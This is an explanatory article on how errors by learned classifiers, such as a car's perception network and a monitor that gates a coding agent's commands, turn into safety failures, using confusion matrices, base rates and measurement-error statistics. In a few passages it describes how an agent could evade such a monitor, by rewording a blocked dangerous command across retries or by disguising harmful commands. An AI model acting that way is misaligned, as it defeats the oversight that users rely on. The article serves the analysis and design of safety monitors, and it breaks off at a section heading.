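# How misclassifications by learned perception models affect safety decisions

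## How a classifier's error becomes a safety failure

A learned perception model is a program, usually a neural network, that turns raw input into a short description of the world. Its developers train it on many examples already paired with the right description, instead of writing the rules themselves. The model may describe a camera image with a word such as "pedestrian", or a record of an AI system's actions as "safe" or "dangerous". A model that chooses from a fixed list of descriptions is a classifier, and the descriptions are its classes. A misclassification occurs when the reported class differs from the true one.

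Many safety decisions now depend on classifiers. A driverless car brakes if its network detects a person in the road, and some AI agents can run a command only if a second model classifies it as safe. Every classifier makes errors, and the harm they do depends on how frequent they are, how common danger is, and how the rest of the system responds to a wrong classification.

### From the true state to the action

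Most automated vehicles follow the same sequence, which Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, summarise as perceive, plan, act. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025), a more formal treatment, separates the true state, the sensor's observation of it, the estimate that a learned module computes from the observation, and the control action. Information can be lost at more than one of these points. In fog, the camera may not record a pedestrian at all, while on a clear day it may record her and the network may still label her a signpost. In both cases, the controller, which turns the reported state into an action, receives a report that omits the pedestrian.

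Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the whole arrangement as one equation:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\, g(h(x_t, e)))$$

Here $x_t$ is the true state at time $t$, such as the car's position, speed and distance from the vehicle ahead. The perception module $h$ takes that state and environmental conditions $e$, such as rain or low light, and produces an output. The controller $g$ turns that output into steering and braking, and $f$, the physics of the car, turns the old state and the action into a new state. The new state then goes back into $h$, so the system is a closed loop in which each action affects the classifier's next input.

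Engineers can often prove that a controller is safe. A common method is to pick a set of safe states and show that, from any state in the set, the controller's action keeps the car in the set. The proof assumes a perfect observer in place of $h$. With a real network, the controller still picks the right action for the reported state, but the car may actually be in a different one. For example, if the network wrongly reports an empty road, the controller keeps the car going and may hit someone. As Miao and colleagues point out, a controller that is safe under perfect perception is therefore not guaranteed to be safe when it relies on a neural network's reports.

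Other safety methods also depend on accurate perception. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) describes this problem for control barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions that keep a system inside its safe set. The conditions require the true state, but the controller has only an estimate. Oboril and colleagues make a similar point about Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of careful driving that can keep a car's planned actions safe if perception is free of error. The proofs behind these methods are valid, but they assume that perception is correct. To remove that assumption, an engineer would have to show that the action is safe in every true state that could have produced the perception module's report. This requires knowing how the module errs, and neural networks do not come with a specification of their errors.

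### A car and a coding agent

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) describes a car driving along a road, divided into cells, towards a stretch of sidewalk that holds a pedestrian, some other object, or nothing. At each time step, a network reports one of these three classes, and the controller treats the report as true. If the report is "pedestrian", the controller aims to stop the car just before that stretch. If it is "object", the car slows to a crawl, and if it is "empty", the car accelerates to its maximum speed. The car fails if it doesn't stop for a pedestrian or if it stops when there is none.

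The second case is a coding agent, a language model that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, a setting called auto mode has a second model review the agent's actions in place of the user. The second model is both a monitor, because it judges another AI system's actions, and a gate, because it decides whether an action goes ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the standard setting for several of the company's subscription plans.

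According to Anthropic's documentation, the user's own rules settle some actions first, and most file reads and edits inside the project folder pass without review. Most other actions, including most shell commands, go to the monitor. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The designers removed those so that neither a persuasive agent nor hostile text in a web page could sway the decision. As a result, if the user never named a particular job on a server, the monitor cannot determine whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

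The two systems line up as follows.

| Step | Car | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| True state | What is on the sidewalk | What the command would do, and whether the user authorised it |
| Sensor | Camera image | Partial transcript of the session |
| Classifier | Perception network | Monitor |
| Reported class | Pedestrian, object or empty | Dangerous or safe |
| Controller | Speed and braking logic | Permission rule |
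| Action | Car stops, slows or speeds up | Command runs or does not |

The car's speed can change by only one unit per step, so a correct classification in the last few cells before the sidewalk may come too late, while an error farther away may do no harm because there is room to recover. Commands have no momentum, but a command such as a deletion takes effect when it runs and may be impossible to undo.

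The car also gets many looks at the same pedestrian. If the network misses her on 10% of looks, and errors on successive looks are independent, the chance that it misses her three times in a row is one in a thousand. (Fog would break the independence assumption, since it causes the same error on every look.) The gate normally judges a given command once, but after a block the agent receives the reason and can propose something else. Anthropic instructs the agent to look for a safer path and not to route around the block, and hands control back to a human after three blocks in a row. An agent that ignored the instruction and reworded the same dangerous command would get three attempts. With the same 10% error rate and independent errors, the chance that at least one gets through is about 27%. Repetition makes the car safer and the gate less safe because, in this model, the pedestrian stays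 the same whatever the network reports, while the agent's next command depends on the last verdict.

### Error rates, base rates and what a verdict is worth

The standard record of a classifier's errors is the confusion matrix, a table showing, for each true class, how often the classifier reports each class. Badithela and colleagues need a three-by-three table, but for a gate, a two-by-two table is enough, and two rates determine all its entries. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous cases that the classifier reports as safe. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of safe cases that it reports as dangerous.

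A developer can usually reduce missed detections by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Many monitors first produce a score, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest way to turn it into a decision, which is to raise an alarm as soon as the output's estimated safety drops below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more unsafe output but also interrupts more safe output, so reducing both errors requires a better score.

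Neither rate gives the probability that a particular verdict is right. That probability is the predictive value, and it depends on the base rate as well, which is the share of all cases that are truly dangerous. Take an invented example. A coding agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and the gate has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. On average this happens:

| | Gate blocks | Gate allows | Total |
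|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe actions | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 109 | about 9,891 | 10,000 |

The classifier lets one dangerous action run and blocks about 100 safe ones. Of the roughly 109 blocks, 9 are correct, a predictive value of about 8%. An "allow" verdict is wrong only about once in 9,900 times, mostly because few of the actions were dangerous.

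With base rate $b$, miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $a$, the predictive value of a block is

$$\frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)a}$$

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) gives this formula, with different names for the terms, for the positive predictive value of a medical test. When $b$ is small, the second part of the denominator is much larger than the first. If the gate caught all ten dangerous actions, the predictive value of a block would rise only from 8% to 9%. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 15%. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, almost half of the original gate's blocks would be correct.

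People tend to overlook this, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) warned of it with nearly the same numbers, using an example of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It calculated that even with a lie detector better than any it expected to see in the field, at least 95% of the people who failed would be innocent of spying. If the same test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, most of those who failed would be guilty. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the same reasoning to alarms for computer break-ins. It assumed that about 2 in every 100,000 log records belonged to an intrusion. Even a detector that missed nothing would then need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. *PreAct-Bench* (2026),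 a benchmark for AI monitors that must predict misbehaviour before it happens, takes base rates into account by scoring monitors on predictive value at an assumed base rate of 8%, as well as on miss rate.

An AI monitor's false-alarm rate is an average over the safe cases its testers happened to include, and some safe cases look much more like attacks than others. The rate can therefore change with the setting, whereas Monaghan and colleagues treat both error rates as more or less fixed properties of a test and expect only the predictive values to vary between populations. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the share of alerts that are right depends on the mix of safe cases as well as on how rare attacks are. The 1% in the example could be accurate for routine file handling and quite wrong for a day of server maintenance.

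### The same error, harmless or fatal

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides most of this. The gate in the example is right 99.0% of the time. A gate that allowed everything would let all ten dangerous actions run, yet its accuracy would be 99.9% because those ten would be its only errors.

Even a full confusion matrix only counts errors, and how much each error matters depends on the controller. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, give an example in which a car two metres wide can drive straight on or brake hard. The planner assigns a penalty of 10 to hitting a traffic cone, 5 to braking wherever the cone is, and 0 to driving past it. The cone is two to three metres to one side, out of the way, but the perception module places it two metres further in, where the car would hit it. The planner therefore compares a penalty of 10 with a penalty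 of 5 and brakes unnecessarily. If the module had instead placed the cone two to three metres out on the other side of the car, the error would have been much larger, about five metres, but the car would have correctly driven on. If the cone had been in the car's path and the module had placed it two metres away, out of the path, the car would have hit it. Li and Yang therefore split any perception error into a part that changes the planner's comparison between actions and a part that does not.

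Oboril and colleagues similarly consider a perception error safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision, either by causing an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or by preventing a necessary one. The consequences of such an error also depend on the surroundings. Braking hard for a phantom obstacle is a nuisance on an empty road but may cause a collision when another car is following closely. Failing to detect the car ahead may have no consequences if that car is pulling away, but can cause a fatal crash if it is standing still. In the sidewalk model, too, some confusions are much worse than others because of how the controller responds. Misclassifying a pedestrian as an "object" still makes a fast car slow down, as it should at first, whereas misclassifying a pedestrian as "empty" makes it speed up.

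For the coding agent, the damage from the one dangerous action that runs depends on what the command can reach. Deleting a folder that has a backup wastes some time, but deleting a company's only copy of its customer database could be ruinous. The harm from the 100 false alarms depends on what happens after a block. If every block ended the session, and false alarms occurred at random, only about 5% of sessions with 300 safe actions would reach the end. Anthropic's gate sends the refusal back to the agent, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. If each block went to a human reviewer instead, more than nine in ten would be false alarms, and Axelsson expected that a security officer in that position would soon learn to ignore alarms altogether. The reviewer would then miss dangerous actions that the classifier had correctly flagged.

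Several kinds of evidence help show how large these effects are in practice. Statisticians have long studied how input errors affect conclusions, including through attenuation, the shrinking of an estimated effect towards zero. Control engineers calculate failure probabilities from confusion matrices, and they use simulations and hardware to test controllers built to tolerate perception errors. Evidence on driverless cars on public roads comes from accident investigations and recalls. Evidence on AI monitors comes from measurements of deployed gates, experiments on whether a monitor fails on the same cases as other checks, and audits of reference labels, the judgements testers treat as correct when scoring a classifier.

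## What the statistics of measurement error predicts

Statisticians studied this problem long before learned perception models existed. A researcher who studies diet and disease rarely knows what people ate, only what they wrote on a questionnaire. An engineer who studies crashes may likewise know only the distances that a perception module reported. A regression that allows for error in such an input, as well as in the outcome, is called an errors-in-variables model. It predicts how far conclusions based on the reported input will differ from those based on the true input, which depends on how the error arises.

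### Noise added to the truth

In the classical model, the reading $W$ is the true value $X$ plus an error $U$ that averages zero and is unrelated to $X$:

$$W = X + U$$

A range sensor with random jitter roughly fits this description. Because $X$ and $U$ are unrelated, their variances add, so the readings spread out more widely than the true values do. The share of the readings' variance that comes from the truth is the reliability ratio:

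$$\lambda = \frac{\operatorname{var}(X)}{\operatorname{var}(X) + \operatorname{var}(U)}$$

Now suppose that an outcome depends on the true value, $Y = \beta X + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to both $X$ and $U$. An analyst who has only the readings fits a line of $Y$ on $W$. The slope of that line is the covariance of $W$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $W$. The error leaves the covariance at $\beta\operatorname{var}(X)$ but adds $\operatorname{var}(U)$ to the variance, so the slope becomes

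$$\frac{\beta \operatorname{var}(X)}{\operatorname{var}(X) + \operatorname{var}(U)} = \lambda\beta$$

Since $\lambda$ is below 1 whenever there is any error, the estimated effect shrinks towards zero. This is called attenuation. Arslan (2026), in *Berkson Error*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 3,000 cases each, with a true slope of 0.8 and an error whose standard deviation was 0.7 times that of the true values. The average estimate was 0.54, and none of the 1,000 confidence intervals contained 0.8. Larger datasets would have narrowed the intervals around the wrong value. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) lists the belief that a large sample makes up for measurement error as the first of the five myths it addresses.

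The same ratio gives the best guess of the true value behind a single reading. As *Quantifying the short-term effects of air pollution on health* explains, this guess is a weighted average of the overall mean $\mu$ and the reading:

$$(1-\lambda)\mu + \lambda W$$

Suppose that distances to the car ahead average 50 m with a standard deviation of 10 m, and that the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 5 m. Then $\lambda$ is 100/125, or 0.8, and a reading of 70 m implies a true distance of 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 70 = 66 m on average. This is less than 70 m because true distances of 65 m are more common than true distances of 75 m, so a reading of 70 m is more often a 65 m gap overestimated by 5 m than a 75 m gap underestimated by 5 m.

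If distances and errors both follow a normal distribution, the true distance is below 70 m in about 81% of cases where the reading is 70 m. A controller that uses such long readings without correction therefore usually has less room than they indicate. Short readings tend to err on the safe side. When the reading is 30 m, the true distance is 34 m on average, so the controller brakes a little early.

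### Predictions that vary too little

A network trained on noisy inputs can learn to make predictions that are too close to the average. Ting (2026), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, showed this by training a small neural network on the relation $y = 2x$ with random noise added to the inputs. When the true inputs were three times as spread out as the noise, predictions rose by about 0.9 for each unit increase in the true output. When the two were equally spread out, predictions rose by about 0.5. Both figures match the formula for $\lambda$. Penalising large weights, a standard way to reduce overfitting, did not change the results.

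Ting calls this underestimation of extremes, which is correct for a given true distance, because when an object is 75 m away, the network's reports average less than 75 m. For a given report, however, the bunching makes the network right on average. In the distance example, a network that has learned the best guess turns a raw reading of 70 m into a report of 66 m, and the true distance averages 66 m across the cases where it reports 66 m.

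The error in such a report has a different structure from sensor noise:

$$X = W + U$$

Here $W$ is the network's report, and $U$ is unrelated to $W$ rather than to $X$. Statisticians call this Berkson error, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1950. *Berkson measurement error in epidemiology* (Freedman, 2018) recounts his example of a laboratory pipette. The technician aims for a fixed volume, and the amount that reaches the test tube varies around it. The paper's other examples include values computed from a prediction equation, and a trained network's outputs are values of this kind.

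A well-calibrated predictor behaves this way almost by definition. Across all the cases in which it reports a given distance, the true distance averages that value, so when it reports 66 m, the true distance is 66 m on average. The remaining error therefore averages zero at each value of $W$ and is uncorrelated with $W$. If true distances tended to exceed the high reports, for example, training could have improved the network by raising those reports.

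The argument holds only for data like the network's training data. Suppose we use the same network on a road where distances average 30 m, with the same spread. A raw reading of 70 m now implies an average true distance of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 70 = 62 m, but the network still reports 66 m.

Berkson error does not bias the estimated slope. The covariance of $W$ and $Y$ is $\beta\operatorname{var}(W)$, and dividing it by $\operatorname{var}(W)$ gives $\beta$. In Arslan's simulations of this case, the estimates averaged 0.80, the true value. However, the variance of the truth is the variance of the reports plus the variance of the error, so the reports vary less than the truth and understate how often extreme states occur. The figures below are for the distance example, with normal distributions.

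| Distances taken from | Standard deviation | Cases below 25 m, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor readings | 11.2 m | 12.7 |
| The truth | 10.0 m | 6.2 |
| Calibrated predictions | 8.9 m | 2.6 |

An engineer who used the network's log to count how often another car came within 25 m would find fewer than half of the true cases, while one who used the raw readings would count twice as many as there were. Freedman's real example, from a study of diet, is more extreme. An equation predicted people's potassium intake from a questionnaire, their sex and their age. On a logarithmic scale, the predictions had a variance of 0.0239 and the error around them had a variance of 0.0682, so the standard deviation of the true intakes was nearly twice that of the predicted ones. Freedman's remedy is to stretch the predictions until their spread matches that of the true values, but an analyst needs outside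 information to know how far to stretch them.

Freedman also warns that Berkson error causes bias when the prediction stands in for the outcome, although it is commonly said to cause none. In the same diet study, the predicted potassium density of 50-year-old women's diets was 1,093 mg per 1,000 kcal for those with a high-school education and 1,159 for those with a postgraduate one. Unbiased estimates were 996 and 1,216, a difference more than three times as large. An engineer who compares two braking rules using the following distances that a network reports could underestimate the better rule's advantage in the same way.

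Bias can also return when a regression has several predicted inputs. Arslan simulated two correlated inputs with true effects of 0.6 and 0.4. When each input was predicted from only its own noisy measurement, the estimated effects were 0.67 and 0.53. When each was predicted from both measurements, the estimates were 0.60 and 0.40. Distance and closing speed are also correlated, so the same bias could arise if separate modules estimate each from only its own measurement.

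### Flagged and unflagged actions

A monitor reports a class instead of a number, but its errors also attenuate effects. Consider a monitor that records its verdicts but doesn't block actions, so flagged actions still have their consequences. Let $r_1$ be the probability that a dangerous action causes harm, and $r_0$ the probability that a safe one does. Assume for now that the monitor's error is nondifferential, meaning that given an action's true class, the verdict is unrelated to whether harm follows. Dangerous actions that the monitor missed then cause harm as often as those it flagged.

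Write PPV for the predictive value of a flag and NPV for the predictive value of a "safe" verdict. The flagged group is a mixture of dangerous and safe actions, and so is the unflagged group, so their rates of harm are

$$\text{flagged: } \text{PPV}\, r_1 + (1-\text{PPV})\, r_0$$

$$\text{unflagged: } (1-\text{NPV})\, r_1 + \text{NPV}\, r_0$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$(\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1)(r_1 - r_0)$$

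The observed difference is the true difference multiplied by a factor that depends only on the two predictive values. A simulation in *Linking Potentially Misclassified Healthy Food Access to Diabetes Prevalence* (2025) closely matches this formula, although it used a more complicated model. With an NPV of 0.75 and a PPV of 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, the formula predicts that the estimate will be 75%, 65% or 55% smaller than the true effect. The simulated biases, read as shares of the true effect, were 74.6%, 64.8% and 55.1%.

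In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, a flag was right about 8% of the time and a "safe" verdict was almost always right, so the factor is about 0.08. Suppose that half of all dangerous actions cause harm and one in a thousand safe ones do. The true difference in harm rates is 49.9 percentage points, but the monitor's records would show a difference of only 4.1 points between flagged and unflagged actions. Someone reading those records might conclude that the actions the monitor is meant to detect are fairly harmless.

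Most of this loss comes from the low base rate. If half of the actions were dangerous, a monitor with the same miss rate and false-alarm rate would have a factor of 0.90. The problem would therefore barely appear on a test set with equal numbers of safe and dangerous cases.

### How error can exaggerate an effect

These results encourage another myth listed by Van Smeden and colleagues, that because error only weakens effects, an effect that shows up despite it must be real and probably larger than it looks. One reason this inference fails is differential error, where the verdict is related to the outcome even among cases of the same true class. *STRATOS guidance document on measurement error and misclassification of variables*, a 2020 review for epidemiologists by Keogh, Shaw and colleagues, treats the distinction between differential and non-differential error as one of the basic concepts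 of the subject.

Monitors with the same confusion matrix can give different estimates of how often dangerous actions cause harm. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, that five of those ten cause harm, and that no safe action does. A monitor flags five of the dangerous actions and raises no false alarms. If its error is nondifferential, about half of the flagged actions cause harm, which is the true rate for dangerous actions. If it instead flags exactly the five that cause harm, every flagged action is harmful, and the effect of danger looks twice as large as it is. If it flags the other five, no flagged action causes harm, and dangerous actions look harmless.

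Testers cannot ensure that a classifier's errors are unrelated to the outcome just by hiding the outcome from it. Van Smeden and colleagues describe a health study that asks people about their family history of a disease before anyone falls ill. People with a strong family history tend to remember it more accurately and are also more likely to develop the disease, so the error is related to an outcome that has not yet happened. Similarly, a monitor judges a command before it runs, but some feature of the command may make it both harder to classify and more destructive. An agent that disguised its most harmful commands would create this link deliberately.

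Applying a threshold can also make error differential. Suppose a perception module calls a car "near" if its distance reading is below 40 m, and the reading has random error with a standard deviation of 5 m. A car that is really at 41 m belongs in the "far" class, but the module calls it "near" 42% of the time. This almost never happens for a car at 60 m. Among cars that are truly "far", the misclassified ones therefore tend to be closer than the rest and more likely to be hit. The sensor's error is unrelated to the outcome, but dividing the readings into two classes makes the misclassification related to it. *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* describes the same effect in simulated medical test results, where random error unrelated to infection appeared to misclassify infected and uninfected individuals at different rates once the results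 were in categories. Many monitors compute a score and then apply a threshold, so nondifferential error is a strong assumption for them.

With more than two classes, even nondifferential error can exaggerate the difference between two of them. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that the estimated effect for each reported class is a mixture of the true effects, with weights from the confusion matrix. In the sidewalk example, suppose that failing to slow down causes an average harm of 60 units for a pedestrian, 10 for an object and 0 for an empty sidewalk. If 30% of the cases reported as "object" are really pedestrians, and the other reports are correct, the average harm for "object" is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25. The error widens the gap between "object" and "empty" from 10 to 25 and narrows the gap between "pedestrian" and "object"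 from 50 to 35.

Continuous readings can also make the estimate too large. According to *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025), this happens when the correlation between the error $U$ and the true value $X$ is below $-\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(U)/\operatorname{var}(X)}$. A network that compressed its reports too far would meet this condition. For example, if it always reported each metre of true deviation from 50 m as half a metre, the estimated effect per metre would double.

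*Random measurement error* (Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues, 2018) used three examples from heart research to show that purely random error in an input, or in a variable the analyst wants to adjust for, can lead to overestimates as well as underestimates. In a study of crashes, adjusting for a noisy speed measurement removes only part of the effect of speed, and some of the remainder may then look like an effect of distance. Errors in input and outcome may also have a common cause. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* mentions people who report both their exposure and their illness on one questionnaire. If one language model decides both whether an action was dangerous and whether harm followed, a misreading of the session could produce both labels, making danger and harm appear linked even if they were not.

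The attenuation result concerns the slope of a straight line, whereas safety decisions usually depend on a threshold. Error can easily increase a count of emergencies, as in the table above, where random noise doubled the apparent number of cars within 25 m. Correcting the reading does not solve the controller's problem either. Suppose a car needs 60 m to stop and the reading is 70 m. The best guess is 66 m, which appears to leave enough room, but the true distance varies around 66 m with a standard deviation of about 4.5 m, so it is less than 60 m in about 9% of such cases. To keep that risk below one in a thousand, the controller would need a reading of about 80 m. Even that figure assumes normal errors, and a perception network that occasionally misses an object makes large errors more often than a normal distribution allows.

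### Machine predictions used as regressors

Economists and political scientists now routinely have language models label thousands of documents, then use the labels as regression inputs. They have run into all of these problems, and their data show how large the distortions can be.

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, studied 35,618 LinkedIn job postings. A language model with 7 billion parameters labelled each one as remote or not, and a regression then compared the pay of the two groups. With the original labels, the regression estimated that remote jobs paid about 9% more. After an audit checked a sample of the labels against the text of the postings, Farahat put the gap at about 15%.

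The usual quality check is to read some of the postings that the model flagged and count how many are really remote. This would not have revealed the problem, because the model's false-alarm rate was below 1% in every part of the data. However, the model missed 55% of the remote postings, and the missed ones paid about 8% more than comparable ones that it caught. It tended to recognise short postings that announced remote work at the top and to overlook long ones that mentioned it once, and the long ones were for better-paid jobs. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, two-thirds of the bias disappeared, which shows that most of it came from which postings the model missed rather than how many.

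The figures come from one dataset and one fairly small model, so they will not carry over to an AI monitor. The mechanism could still apply, because a monitor that reads long sessions may also overlook a dangerous step that appears once among hundreds of ordinary ones. If such sessions also do the most harm, a team that reviews only the blocked actions would repeat the check that failed on LinkedIn. Farahat finds that false alarms cause most of the bias when errors are random and the class of interest is rare, but that misses cause most of it once the missed cases differ from the caught ones by about half of the effect under study.

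*When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, 2026) proposes a correction that needs no hand-checked labels. The method splits the original data at random and computes a separate measure from each part, giving two readings of the same quantity, $W_1 = X + U_1$ and $W_2 = X + U_2$. If the errors $U_1$ and $U_2$ are unrelated, the covariance of the readings is $\operatorname{var}(X)$. Dividing the covariance of $W_2$ and $Y$ by this covariance, instead of by the variance of a single reading, which includes noise, gives $\beta$.

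Canen and Enamorado applied the method to an earlier study of more than half a million speeches in the German parliament, which had found that speeches whose language was more typical of women drew fewer reactions. For most outcomes, the correction made the effect 50% to 100% larger. It also enlarged the effect in a study of how political risk influenced Chinese firms' spending on poverty relief. Attenuation would explain both increases, although nobody knows the true effects. In simulations, where the true effects are known, the corrected estimates were often within 0.01 of them.

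The method assumes that the two errors are unrelated. In the distance example, suppose that two sensors each have an error variance of 25, but that 15 of this comes from fog that affects both. The covariance of their readings is then 115 instead of 100, so the correction raises the slope from 80% of its true value to only 87%. Canen and Enamorado acknowledge that errors may be correlated in many settings. They also treat the model's average answer across runs as the target. If a monitor always classifies a certain kind of dangerous command as safe, every split of the data will contain the same mistake and the correction will not remove it.

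Companies and regulators often lack records of customers' race and infer it from names and addresses. Xin and colleagues studied how errors in this inference affect estimates of racial disparities in American insurance premiums, by comparing inferred race with the race that voters in North Carolina had reported themselves. They found that misclassification blended the groups' average premiums and pulled the estimated disparities towards the majority group. But the errors also varied with a neighbourhood's racial make-up and wealth, and they remained related to premiums after statistical adjustment. As a result, some disparities came out too small and others too large, even when overall accuracy was high.

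### Acting on a single verdict

A researcher who wants to know how much harm dangerous actions cause needs to correct for attenuation, but the attenuated figure is the right one for a gate that must decide about one command from one verdict. In the monitor's records above, about 4.2% of flagged actions caused harm, and that is also the correct forecast for the next flagged action as long as the base rate and the error rates stay the same. An engineer who applied the corrected estimate to every flag would be treating each flagged command as certainly dangerous.

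The decision also depends on what each mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the command is dangerous, given the monitor's report. Let $b$ now stand for the cost of blocking a safe command and $h$ for the cost of allowing a dangerous one, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking then has an expected cost of $(1-p)b$, and allowing has an expected cost of $ph$. Blocking is cheaper when $ph > (1-p)b$, which rearranges to

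$$p > \frac{b}{b+h}$$

If wrongly permitting a command is as harmful as wrongly blocking one, the gate should block only commands that are more likely dangerous than safe. If a wrong permission is 99 times as harmful as a wrong block, the gate should block any command with more than a 1% probability of being dangerous.

For a flag that is right 8% of the time, blocking is worthwhile only if $h$, the damage from a dangerous command, is more than about 11 times $b$, the loss from a wrong block. If a wrong block delays the agent by one minute while it finds another way, the gate should block a flagged command only when the possible damage would take more than about 11 minutes to repair. Losing a database would meet that threshold, though losing a draft might not. If each wrong block instead took 20 minutes of an employee's time, the threshold would rise to about three hours and 40 minutes. If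 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous instead of 10, $h$ would need to be only about 1.1 times $b$.

The same rule applies to commands that the monitor labels safe. In the example, about one in 9,900 of these is dangerous, so the gate should block them too if $h$ is more than about 9,900 times $b$. The best decision therefore depends on the monitor's label only when $h/b$ is between about 11 and 9,900. Below that range the gate should allow every command, even flagged ones, and above it the gate should block every command. If a wrong block wastes one minute, the upper limit corresponds to about 165 hours of damage, or four working weeks. Some commands that a coding agent can run would do more damage than that. Blocking all of them would stop the agent from doing its job, and each wrong block would then waste far more than a minute, so in practice such commands need a backup or a second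 check.

A single threshold for every command is therefore hard to justify. If the monitor gives a calibrated probability, the gate could compare it with a different limit for each command, depending on what that command can reach. A score that only ranks commands from safer to riskier is not enough, because the rule requires a probability.

### Where the error structure comes from

These predictions assume a form and size of error that the reported data often cannot confirm. In the distance example, the readings have a variance of 125. True distances with a standard deviation of 10 m and an error of 5 m would produce that variance, but so would true distances with a standard deviation of 11 m and an error of 2 m. The best estimate of the true distance behind a reading of 70 m is 66 m in the first case and 69.4 m in the second. *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* (McCoy, Wooten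 and Peterson, 2026) explains that if everything follows a normal distribution, adding the outcome to the analysis does not show which case is true. The paper assumes that the error variance is known, and suggests estimating it from separate calibration data or from repeated measurements. Repeated measurements reveal errors that vary between readings, but an error that recurs every time, such as one caused by a fog bank in front of the camera, can be mistaken for part of the true distance.

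For a monitor, the equivalent information is its miss rate and false-alarm rate on the actions it will judge. Estimating these rates requires a sample with trustworthy labels. Such a sample is also the starting point for the Rogan-Gladen correction of an observed base rate and for prediction-powered inference, which combines a few checked labels with many machine-made ones.

When no such sample exists, van Smeden and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis under a range of plausible errors. Suppose the false-alarm rate in the 10,000-action example is known only to be between 0.5% and 2%. A flag is then right 15% of the time at the lower rate and 4% at the higher. For blocking to be worthwhile, a wrong permission must be at least 5.5 times as harmful as a wrong block at the lower rate, and at least 22 times as harmful at the higher. If a typical dangerous command does a thousand times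 as much harm as a retry, blocking is worthwhile across the whole range, but if it does only ten times as much, a gate's designer needs a more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate.

The formulas also treat cases as separate draws from a fixed population. In a closed loop, the controller's actions change that population. A car that accelerates whenever its measured distance is 70 m will soon be closer to the vehicle ahead, so the mean and spread of the distances, and therefore $\lambda$, depend partly on how the controller responds to measurement errors.

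## Calculating a system's failure probability from a confusion matrix

Control engineers calculate a system's failure probability by following the system one step at a time. At each step, they take the probability of each possible perception output from a confusion matrix and work out what the controller would do in response. They then add up the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure. They work step by step because the system's actions affect what it perceives next. When a car brakes, for example, it changes what its camera will see, so an error rate measured on a fixed set of images doesn't directly give the probability of a crash.

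### From a matrix to a Markov chain

Badithela and colleagues did this for the car and sidewalk described earlier. Their road has 65 cells, and the sidewalk is beside cell 57. The car must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise. It must never stop in an earlier cell. They wrote these requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually happen, so that software can check them.

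The calculation starts from a confusion matrix. One of theirs, chosen for illustration, looks like this:

| Network reports | Truly a pedestrian | Truly an object | Truly empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The next step is to fix the true state, for example a pedestrian, and list every combination of position and speed that the car could have. For each combination and each possible report, the controller's rules determine the car's next position and speed. Several reports may lead to the same result, so the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is the sum over those reports:

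$$P(s, s') = \sum_{y\,:\,K(s,y)=s'} C(y, x)$$

Here $x$ is what is really on the sidewalk, $y$ is the network's report, $C(y,x)$ is the matrix entry for that pair, and $K(s,y)$ is the state the controller takes the car to. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of moving to each state depends only on the current state.

Suppose the car starts in cell 1 at its maximum speed of 10. It moves ten cells in the first step whatever the network reports. If the network reports "pedestrian" or "object", which has probability 12/15, the car arrives in cell 11 at speed 9. If it reports "empty", which has probability 3/15, the car arrives at speed 10. The same procedure gives the transitions from these two states and from every later state.

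The probability of success is 1 for the state in which the car has stopped in cell 56 and 0 for the states in which it has driven past. For any other state, it is the average of the probabilities for the states that can follow, weighted by how likely each is to come next. Programs called probabilistic model checkers solve these equations, and Badithela and colleagues used one called Storm. They repeat the calculation for an object and for an empty sidewalk, since each true state has its own column in the matrix and therefore its own chain.

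### Speed and helpful errors

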